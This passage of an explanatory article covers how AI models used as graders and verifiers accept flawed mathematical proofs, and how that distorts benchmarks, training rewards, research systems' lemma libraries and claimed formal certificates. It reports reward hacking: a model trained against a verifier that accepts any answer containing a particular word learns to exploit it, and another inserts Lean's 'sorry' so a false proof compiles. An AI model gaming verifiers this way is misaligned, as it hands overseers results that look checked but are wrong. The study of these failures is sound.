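The proportion of right proofs can also be far lower than in any of these tests. In one study, researchers used Google's Gemini to screen 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Erdős problems, and experts evaluated what remained. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), they counted 13 as addressed, five with apparently new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. Calculating a false acceptance rate would also require the number of wrong candidates that the model passed and the experts rejected. But if only 13 of 700 candidate proofs were right,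 a grader that passed all 13 and just 5% of the others would still give the experts about 34 wrong proofs.

### Why a right final answer sways a grader

Graders are especially likely to accept a wrong proof when its conclusion is right. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, isolated this effect with school-level problems that the models could easily solve. They took correct solutions and, without changing the answer, deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, removed from the question a fact that the solution relied on, or replaced the derivation with circular reasoning. Nine reasoning models then graded the 1,001 flawed solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples that explained why such flaws should lose points.

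Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of the flawed solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1%, GPT-5 to 48.4% and the older o1 to 74.8%. When the answer was wrong as well as the reasoning, no model gave full marks to more than 2.6% of the solutions. Writing style explained part of this gap, because a model had written the solutions with wrong answers from scratch. The gap remained large in a further test with 240 wrong solutions that imitated the style of the originals, where five models gave full marks to between 0.4% and 11%.

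In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The flawed solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that the answer must be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. It credited the solution with the equation $t+2t=60$, which appears nowhere in it, and called the invented principle unnecessary but harmless. Naik and colleagues found the same pattern in olympiad grading, where the grader fills in a missing step and credits the writer with it.

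Sun and colleagues tested whether the answer itself was responsible by adding 1 to the final answer of flawed solutions that four open models had accepted, without altering the reasoning. Between 50% and 87% of the verdicts changed to rejections. In a second test, they kept the original text but replaced the model's internal activity at the answer with what the wrong answer would have produced. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed.

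The graders' written reasoning changed too, so the result shows more than that models notice wrong answers. With the wrong answer in place, they more often criticized flawed steps that they had previously overlooked or excused. Another model sorted these explanations into types and agreed with human readers about three-quarters of the time, so the exact proportions are unreliable. Many graders appear to work out the answer, see that it matches, and then read the steps less critically. Sun and colleagues suspect that training causes this, because it rewards models for reaching correct answers and not for judging arguments, but they did not test that explanation.

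People were less affected. In a test with easier problems, 195 American adults solved 80.8% of the problems and judged 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly, though they scored close to chance on missing steps. The two best models scored above 74.5% on the full set of flawed solutions, so not every model has this weakness to the same degree, and it seems to be shrinking in some newer models.

People could disagree about how serious these flaws are. A shuffled solution to a grade-school problem still contains all the right calculations, and many teachers would forgive a skipped subtraction. In a research proof, however, the missing step may contain all of the difficulty. Proof problems often have no final answer to match, but the theorem may have the same effect on a grader. A grader that already judges the theorem to be true, or can prove it another way, may accept the argument too readily.

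The same habit would make confident errors harder to catch. If a grader solves the problem itself and makes the same mistake as the writer, the two answers match, and the match counts in the proof's favour. A reference solution guards against this because its answer doesn't depend on the grader's own solution. It helps much less when a proof reaches the right conclusion through a wrong argument.

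## When a model's verdict is used as the answer key

People often use a model's verdict in place of an answer key or an expert. If the model accepts a wrong answer, a benchmark may count it as correct, a developer may reward it in training, which can make similar mistakes more likely, and a research system may store it as an established result and use it in later proofs.

### How grading errors change a score

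Let $t$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured pass rate is

$$m = t\,a+(1-t)\,f = f+(a-f)\,t.$$

If $a$ and $f$ are the same for every model and $a$ is larger than $f$, the grader ranks the models correctly but shrinks the differences between their scores to $a-f$ times their true size. Among the university proofs collected by Gonzalez and colleagues, experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's and 76.8% of GPT-5 Pro's. A grader that had Llama 4 Maverick's acceptance rates for both models' proofs (about 98% for right proofs and 74.8% for wrong ones) would pass 94.8% of Gemini's and 92.6% of GPT-5 Pro's. With 272 problems, a difference of 2.2 points could easily be chance.

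Models can change rank if the grader's error rates depend on who wrote the answer. Suppose model B makes more mistakes than model A but writes them up more convincingly:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 50% |
| Measured pass rate | 72.5% | 77% |

B now leads by 4.5 points, although it is really 10 points behind. More problems would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

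A model judge's error rate seems to depend on which model wrote the answer. *From Calculation to Adjudication*, a study of model judges in mathematics, found that judges tended to favour stronger models even when those models' answers were wrong. This bias would usually exaggerate a strong model's lead rather than reverse it, but it could decide the ranking of two models of similar strength.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

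A judge's accuracy may also vary between questions. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can grade a question that it can't answer. Six models answered 200 questions, 40 on mathematics and reasoning and 160 on business and finance, often with calculations. Three analysts labelled each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear consensus. Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The table gives their agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa.

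| Judge | Did the judge solve the question? | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | no | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

The judges were much worse at grading questions they had answered wrongly, and using their own answers as references didn't help. A human reference restored most of their agreement with experts, so the questions could be graded. These models are old, and newer ones can solve more questions, but a benchmark for the newest models consists largely of questions they find hard. A judge could agree well with experts overall and still be close to guessing on the questions that separate the best models.

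A reference has to be right to be useful. The 40 mathematics and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench, a widely used test with references written by GPT-4, 15 of which were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3, because GPT-4 had lost a minus sign, and concluded that the three points lie on a line. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately gave judges wrong references, the judges rejected many right answers, and a slightly wrong reference could be more harmful than no reference. References that GPT-4o wrote and people checked worked nearly as well as references written by people, so a developer can let a model write the references if somebody verifies them.

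### Whether models favour their own answers

A model that grades a benchmark is sometimes also one of the models being tested. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own solutions to MATH-500 problems with those of seven other models. They focused on pairs in which exactly one solution was right. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own solution, that solution was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time.

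The two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 such pairs the judge's own solution is right 960 times and wrong 40 times. If the judge prefers its own solution in 940 of the right cases and 34 of the wrong ones, about 96.5% of its choices in its own favour are correct, but it catches only six of its 40 errors. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict showed less preference for their own wrong solutions, and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought showed the least.

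A model's preference for its own answers needn't be favouritism. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognize a right solution, even when the wrong answer it is compared with came from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. On MATH-500, Gemma 2 27B gave its own wrong answers an average 42.7% probability of being the better answer, and other models' wrong answers 41.3%, so authorship made almost no difference. But for Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 54% and 34%.

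Across 11 judges, the control removed an average of 99% of the apparent self-preference in mathematics. Only the two largest Qwen models still had a statistically clear self-preference, and those results are based on 24 and 20 problems. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference inconsistently and seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

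Which explanation is right matters little for a benchmark score. When a model grades a benchmark it also takes, its own wrong answers are all on questions it failed to solve, where its judgment is poor. Some of the other models' wrong answers will be on questions it can solve. It can therefore have a higher $f$ for its own answers than for theirs without favouring itself, and that difference is enough to change a ranking.

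*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks outside mathematics, shows how a current ranking can depend on the judge. Two of its three judges were also contestants. To measure a judge's self-preference, the researchers took the score it gave itself minus its average score for the other contestants, then subtracted the same difference in the other judges' scores. For example, if a judge gives itself 8 and the other contestants an average of 6, while the other judges give it 7 and those contestants 6.5, its self-preference is $(8-6)-(7-6.5)=1.5$.

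Grok 4.5's excess was only 0.11. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked another model from its developer second of nine, while the other two judges ranked that model fourth. A single judge determined the order at the top of the combined ranking, and the researchers recommend using the neutral judge's order where the two rankings differ.

### How a false acceptance affects training

In training, a verifier's verdicts become rewards, so the model learns to write more of what the verifier accepts. The review *Checking the Checkers* covers 58 studies of what happens when some of these verdicts are wrong. In one, a language model used as the verifier on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

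With this verifier, a right answer earns the reward 83.8% of the time and a wrong one 33.6% of the time. The difference is

$$J=1-0.336-0.162=0.502,$$

which is the factor $a-f$ from the benchmark formula. If the errors are random, training still pushes the model in the right direction on average, at about half the normal strength. At $J=0$ the rewards contain no information, and below zero they favour wrong answers.

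Some models can tolerate a lot of random noise. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. Qwen2.5 7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards.

The Qwen result may also make noisy rewards look more effective than they are. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with completely random rewards. When given 60% of a problem's text, it could also reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems in the set. It had probably seen many of them before, so almost any reward could have seemed to work.

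Verifier errors that the model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Suppose a verifier accepts every solution written in a certain authoritative style, right or wrong, and otherwise has the error rates above. A solution in that style always earns the reward, even on problems the model can't solve, while an ordinary right answer earns it 83.8% of the time. If the model occasionally uses the style, training will make it more common, and the verifier's false acceptance rate will rise even though the verifier hasn't changed.

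Researchers trained a model on arithmetic with a verifier built to accept every answer containing a particular word. The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct verifier. When the word triggered acceptance only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Real verifiers have similar weaknesses, and some judges can be made to accept even empty answers.

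A verifier's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate later. Stronger models' solutions can also be harder to check, even when the models aren't exploiting the verifier. In one study outside training, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

Some systematic errors do little damage because the model can't learn to produce them. In a programming experiment, faulty tests accepted some wrong programs and raised the average training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The damage was greater when researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy across five sets of mathematics problems fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. The model's own wrong answers resemble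 confident errors more closely than random reversals do, since a judge from the same model might accept the same wrong answers every time.

Some developers train a model without reference answers by rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Early in one such run, only 37% of these majority answers were right, but 92% of the reward decisions were, because a wrong attempt correctly gets no reward if it differs from the majority answer, even when that answer is also wrong. For example, if eight attempts give seven different wrong answers and the only repeated one becomes the key, six attempts correctly get no reward and two are rewarded by mistake. This kind of training raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

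The same method can turn scattered errors into confident ones. Each round makes the most common answer more common, and once all the attempts give the same wrong answer, training rewards them all. In a longer run with majority answers, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Average accuracy may not reveal the damage. In results pooled over three models, the models lost the right answer on 21.6% of problems after training and gained it on 0.7%, but the accuracy of single attempts stayed level or rose.

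### What a research system keeps

A system that works on an open problem for days has to decide which intermediate results to trust. It may store a lemma that a verifier has accepted, and later attempts may cite the lemma without proving it again. If 5% of the stored lemmas are false and a proof uses ten, chosen independently, the chance that at least one is false is 40%. A checker that examines only the new proof won't find a mistake in a stored lemma.

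*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) records every step of such a system. The system worked on a problem in which two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and had to find what share the adversary can erase before one person can no longer learn the other's message. A suitable code can survive the loss of 3/5 of the bits and none can survive the loss of 2/3, but mathematicians don't know the exact limit. The researchers ran the system three times, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in turn to write proofs. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694.

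When an attempt produced a claimed proof of the full problem, all three models reviewed it, and the system would accept it only if all three approved. Twelve of the 37 attempts got that far, and the system rejected all twelve. But in ten of these cases, Claude's review had failed with an error or an unreadable reply. The program stored each failure as a rejection, so those ten proofs would have been rejected even if they had been correct. The system gave no warning, and the outcome looked the same as a real unanimous rejection.

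Gemini approved three of the twelve attempts, each of which claimed that the limit is exactly 2/3. It described one as "mathematically rigorous, complete", but GPT-5.4 rejected all three. Claude returned a real review for only two of the twelve attempts, so at least one of the three had no working review besides Gemini's and GPT-5.4's. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced three solutions to an open problem. No expert has examined the three proofs, so the false acceptances are probable, not confirmed. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence for using different models as reviewers, though they did not test whether a second review by Gemini would also have caught the problems.

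The rejected proofs still affected the system's memory. After each attempt, a model extracted every statement that the text made and proved, and did the same with the reviews. Of the 93 lemmas the system stored, 69 came from proof attempts, none of which had passed verification. The other 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One of these is that $p=1/2-p/6$ gives $p=3/7$. The algebra is correct, but the reviewer was working through an argument to refute it. Without that context, a later prover could take 3/7 for a fact about the problem.

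These lemmas reached later provers. The library answered 1,469 queries during the three runs, and 174 of its answers cited at least one lemma from a review. Nearly all of those answers went to the run in which GPT-5.4 wrote the proofs. None of that run's own attempts had reached the reviewers, so the lemmas had come from the other runs through the shared library.

Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the lemmas led to worse proofs. They suggest that a system could ignore reviews when it collects lemmas, label each lemma with its origin, or mark everything from a rejected proof as provisional. It should also record a failed review separately from a rejection, so that somebody can rerun the review.

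### Correcting for known errors

An imperfect judge can still give an accurate score if its error rates are known. Solving the benchmark formula for the true pass rate gives

$$t=\frac{m-f}{a-f}.$$

For model A in the earlier example, this is $(0.725-0.20)/(0.95-0.20)=70\%$, and for model B it is $(0.77-0.50)/(0.95-0.50)=60\%$. The correction restores the right order.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that estimates a model's score using the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers. The method can give a useful range for the score even when those rates are known only within limits. If the judge accepts between 15% and 25% of model A's wrong answers, for instance, model A's true pass rate is between about 68% and 72%. The method can also allow for a judge whose accuracy varies with the kind of output.

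That last feature matters because correcting with an average error rate can leave a ranking wrong. Using the average false acceptance rate of 35% for both models would give estimates of 62.5% for A and 70% for B, so B would still lead. To get the order right, people have to check a sample of each model's answers, or at least of each type of answer on which the judge behaves differently. The correction also magnifies chance variation, because it divides by $a-f$. With Llama 4 Maverick's error rates on the university proofs, the margin of error would grow more than fourfold.

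*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still. For a new model that may be better than any available judge, human graders would still have to do at least half of the grading.

Developers can make a similar correction in training. *Checking the Checkers* describes one method that estimates the false rejection rate by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to another verifier, and then adjusts the training signal. With real verifiers, models trained this way scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than models trained without a correction. But the method assumes that every correct answer has the same chance of being rejected and every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted.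 It failed when the wrong references came from the model's own errors, even when researchers supplied the true error rates.

Correcting an average also doesn't identify which answers are wrong. That may not matter for a benchmark, which reports only a total. But knowing that 5% of a research system's stored lemmas are false doesn't show which ones to remove.

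## Checks that do not rest on a model's opinion

Finding the false lemmas in a library requires a check that doesn't repeat the model's mistakes. The options are to compare an answer with a key, run a program, write the proof in a formal language that a computer can check, or ask an expert. Each certifies something different, and one false claim about prime numbers illustrates most of the differences.

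### A proof with one false step

The claim is that if $p$ and $q$ are different primes, then $pq$ never divides $2^{pq}-2$. It holds for 2 and 3, for instance, because $2^6-2=62$ leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 6. A model might prove it like this:

> Let $p$ be the larger prime, and suppose that $pq$ divides $2^{pq}-2$. By Fermat's little theorem, $2^p$ leaves the same remainder as 2 on division by $p$, so $2^{pq}=(2^p)^q$ leaves the same remainder as $2^q$. Hence $p$ divides $2^q-2=2(2^{q-1}-1)$, and since $p$ is odd, it divides $2^{q-1}-1$. But again by Fermat's little theorem, the smallest positive exponent $e$ for which $p$ divides $2^e-1$ is $p-1$. Since $q-1$ is smaller than that, this is impossible.

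The claim fails for 11 and 31. Their product is 341, and $2^{10}=1024=3\times 341+1$, so $2^{10}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. Its 34th power, $2^{340}$, also leaves 1, so $2^{341}$ leaves 2. The mistake is in the sentence about the smallest exponent. Fermat's theorem guarantees that $p$ divides $2^{p-1}-1$, but a smaller exponent may also work. For 31, the exponent 5 works, because $2^5-1=31$. Every other step is correct, and the wording of the wrong step doesn't make it stand out.

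### Answer keys

A program can compare a final answer with an answer key using very little computation. Suppose a test asks whether the product $pq$ of two different primes can ever divide $2^{pq}-2$. The correct answer is "yes", so the program would mark the proof above wrong for concluding "no", but it wouldn't locate the false step. It would also give full marks to a solution that answers "yes, for example 561", although $561 = 3\times 11\times 17$ has three prime factors. Someone must also know the answer beforehand, so this check can't be used on open problems.

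Answer keys also contain mistakes. In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues rechecked the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, which many of the experiments on voting and debate used. They ran several leading models on every problem and inspected the 219 on which at least one model disagreed with the key. The key was wrong on 10 of these, another 110 were too ambiguous or faulty to keep, and the other 99 were fine.

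Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 apparent errors on the original GSM8K set. On the cleaned version, GSM8K-Platinum, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. So when a strong model scores around 96% on the original set, most of its "errors" may be faults in the test. Even the cleaned version could contain faults, because nobody would have inspected a problem on which every model agreed with a wrong answer key.

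### Running a program

A program can test the products of two different primes in increasing order. The first 102 fit the claim, but the 103rd, 341, is a counterexample. Someone who stopped after a hundred cases would be more confident in a false statement. A computer reaches 341 in a fraction of a second, but for some false claims the first counterexample is too large for any computer to reach. Testing can refute a claim about infinitely many cases but can't prove it.

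Testing the steps of a proof is often better than testing its conclusion. The step about the smallest exponent fails at $p=7$, since 7 divides $2^3-1$, so a program that tried that step on the first few primes would quickly find the mistake and identify the faulty step. This works only for steps with small cases to try, which a step about infinite-dimensional spaces may not have.

The program can be wrong as well. Ordinary floating-point numbers hold about 16 significant digits, so a program that uses them rounds $2^n-2$ up to $2^n$ from $n=55$ onwards. It would get a remainder of 2 instead of 0 when dividing by 341, and would miss the counterexample however far it searched. If the model that wrote the proof also writes the test, both may rest on the same misreading of the problem.

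### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs as code. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, regardless of who wrote the proof or how sure they were. Other programs can recheck a finished proof independently, according to *Lean* (2026), a talk by de Moura, the language's chief architect.

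A formal version of the argument above would get stuck at the step about the smallest exponent. The available theorem is that the smallest exponent divides $p-1$, which doesn't imply that the two are equal. Getting stuck doesn't show that a claim is false, since the author may not have found the right argument. To show that it is false, one can formalise the opposite claim, supply 11 and 31, and have Lean confirm them by calculation.

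What Lean can't check is whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The conclusion of the false claim looks like this in Lean, where `¬` means "not" and `∣` means "divides":

```
¬ (p * q ∣ 2 ^ (p * q) - 2)
```

Suppose a model leaves out the inner brackets:

```
¬ (p * q ∣ 2 ^ p * q - 2)
```

Lean parses the last part as $2^p\times q-2$, which makes the statement true. If $pq$ divided that number, then $q$ would divide 2, so $q$ would be 2. Then $p$ would divide $2^p-1$, but by Fermat's theorem $2^p-1$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. Lean would accept a correct proof of this statement, and a careless reader could mistake it for a proof of the original claim.

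Slips of this kind are dangerous when they make a statement easier to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a harmless example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero. This version is false, because $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so no proof of it would pass.

A specialist can usually check a short statement by reading it, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the groups from which all finite groups are built. The definitions that the theorem depends on are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked those of the most irregular groups. The best evidence that they are right is that the computer accepted the proof. If the code defined one of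 these groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false. This reasoning works for a complete list, but it would not have revealed the missing brackets.

Lean can also accept code without a full proof. The command `sorry` makes Lean accept a step unproved, so a model could put it in place of the argument about the smallest exponent, and the rest of the false proof would compile with a warning. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* adds that some commands hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, which increases the amount of code one has to trust. The kernel itself has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false statement through, so important proofs are worth rechecking with a second program.

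Formal proof has become much cheaper. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Very large proofs still need powerful hardware. According to Xena, when Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the outside mathematician it asked to look at the code ran out of memory and could compile it only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

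A certificate may also cover only part of a result. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), a public build report shows that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which the checked theorem does not prove.

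### Spending few expert hours

Experts can judge a proof in ordinary language and can tell whether a formal statement matches the informal one. Many number theorists would recognise 341 as the smallest composite $n$ that divides $2^n-2$. But a tired reader may skip a phrase like "by Fermat's little theorem". *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers had missed the mistake, as had Claude and GPT models in 12 rounds of review.

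The study's main subject is how to use models to decide what experts read. If $b$ is again the base rate, $c$ the catch rate and $r$ the false rejection rate, then for every right proof that reaches the experts, the number they have to read is on average

$$1+\frac{b\,(1-c)}{(1-b)(1-r)}.$$

If one candidate proof in 20 is correct and nobody filters them, experts read 20 proofs for each correct one. If a filter rejects 5% of the correct proofs and a fraction $c$ of the wrong ones, experts read $1+20(1-c)$ proofs for each correct one, so raising $c$ by ten percentage points saves them two proofs.

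Splitting the check into two steps raised the catch rate. A model first proposes possible errors, looking at the whole proof, then at halves, then at quarters. Separate calls then judge each proposed error 16 times, deciding whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The filter rejects a proof if any one proposed error gets enough votes.

On research questions from First Proof, gpt-oss-120b was better at judging a specific objection than a whole solution. It scored 0.68 at telling right solutions from wrong ones and 0.90 at telling fatal objections from harmless or mistaken ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

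The table gives that model's catch rates with false rejections capped at 5%, and the reading that would follow if one candidate in 20 were right:

| Filter | Catch rate, Putnam problems | Proofs read per right one | Catch rate, First Proof | Proofs read per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Vote of 16 whole-proof checks | 38.4% | 13.3 | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| Proposed errors, then judged | 70.4% | 6.9 | 58.0% | 9.4 |
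| The same, with a trained judge | 89.6% | 3.1 | 62.3% | 8.5 |

These figures are a little optimistic because of how the researchers chose the thresholds, and the 70.4% varied by about 14 points between resampling trials. Extra votes on whole proofs soon stopped helping. The gain is also much smaller on research questions, where expert time is scarcest, than on competition problems.

The filter is still a model's opinion, and a confident error will get past it if the model never proposes it as a possible flaw. Here, an expert spends some time reading the flawed proof, but passing the filter doesn't certify it. A false rejection is worse because people may never look at the rejected proof again, so the researchers cap false rejections and not false acceptances.

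### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro's standards. Reading the manuscripts takes far longer. At 40 hours each, an expert would need about 15 working years to read them all.

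*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that OpenAI had the model formalise in Lean all ten results it released in August. The October papers, however, were at different stages of verification. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." A mathematician who had worked on one of the problems doubted that anyone had properly checked all the October papers.

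By Xena's count, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the code did not always prove the main result. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed that it proved more. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically compared the statements and tested the code, although the post gives no reason to expect failures.

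OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error within a day of releasing them. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A reader could have checked either of those two line by line without finding the mistake. A stored lemma that is wrong poses the same danger on a larger scale.

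One of the withdrawn papers concerned Weil classes, which belong to the same area of geometry as the Hodge conjecture. A human mathematician, Terasoma (2002), also announced a related result in *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles*, but found a fatal mistake and withdrew the paper after ten days with the words "Please forget our result!!"

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The Chinese news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation. So some of the proofs had real errors that OpenAI could fix. The number of withdrawals was still three on November 12.

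The count of three out of 722, or 0.4%, is only a minimum for the error rate. A manuscript is counted only after somebody has found a mistake and OpenAI has failed to repair it, and few of the papers can have had a thorough reading by then. The count also leaves out any wrong proofs that OpenAI discarded before the release, so it can't be used to calculate how often the company's own checks catch mistakes.

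Closer reading would probably turn up more mistakes, though not necessarily fatal ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* ran its filter on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them, which experts confirmed. The main conclusions survived revision. These preprints may not be from the October release, and they aren't a random sample, since they all claimed to solve central problems.

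The withdrawals are also weak evidence of how well Lean protects against errors. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so if three withdrawals fell on papers at random, all three would land on papers without Lean code about one time in six. Since the three go back to a single sign error, it is fairer to count them as one event, which would land on a paper without Lean code more than half the time. The better reason to trust a formalised paper is that a kernel has checked its proof, provided that somebody has compiled the code and confirmed that it states the paper's theorem.
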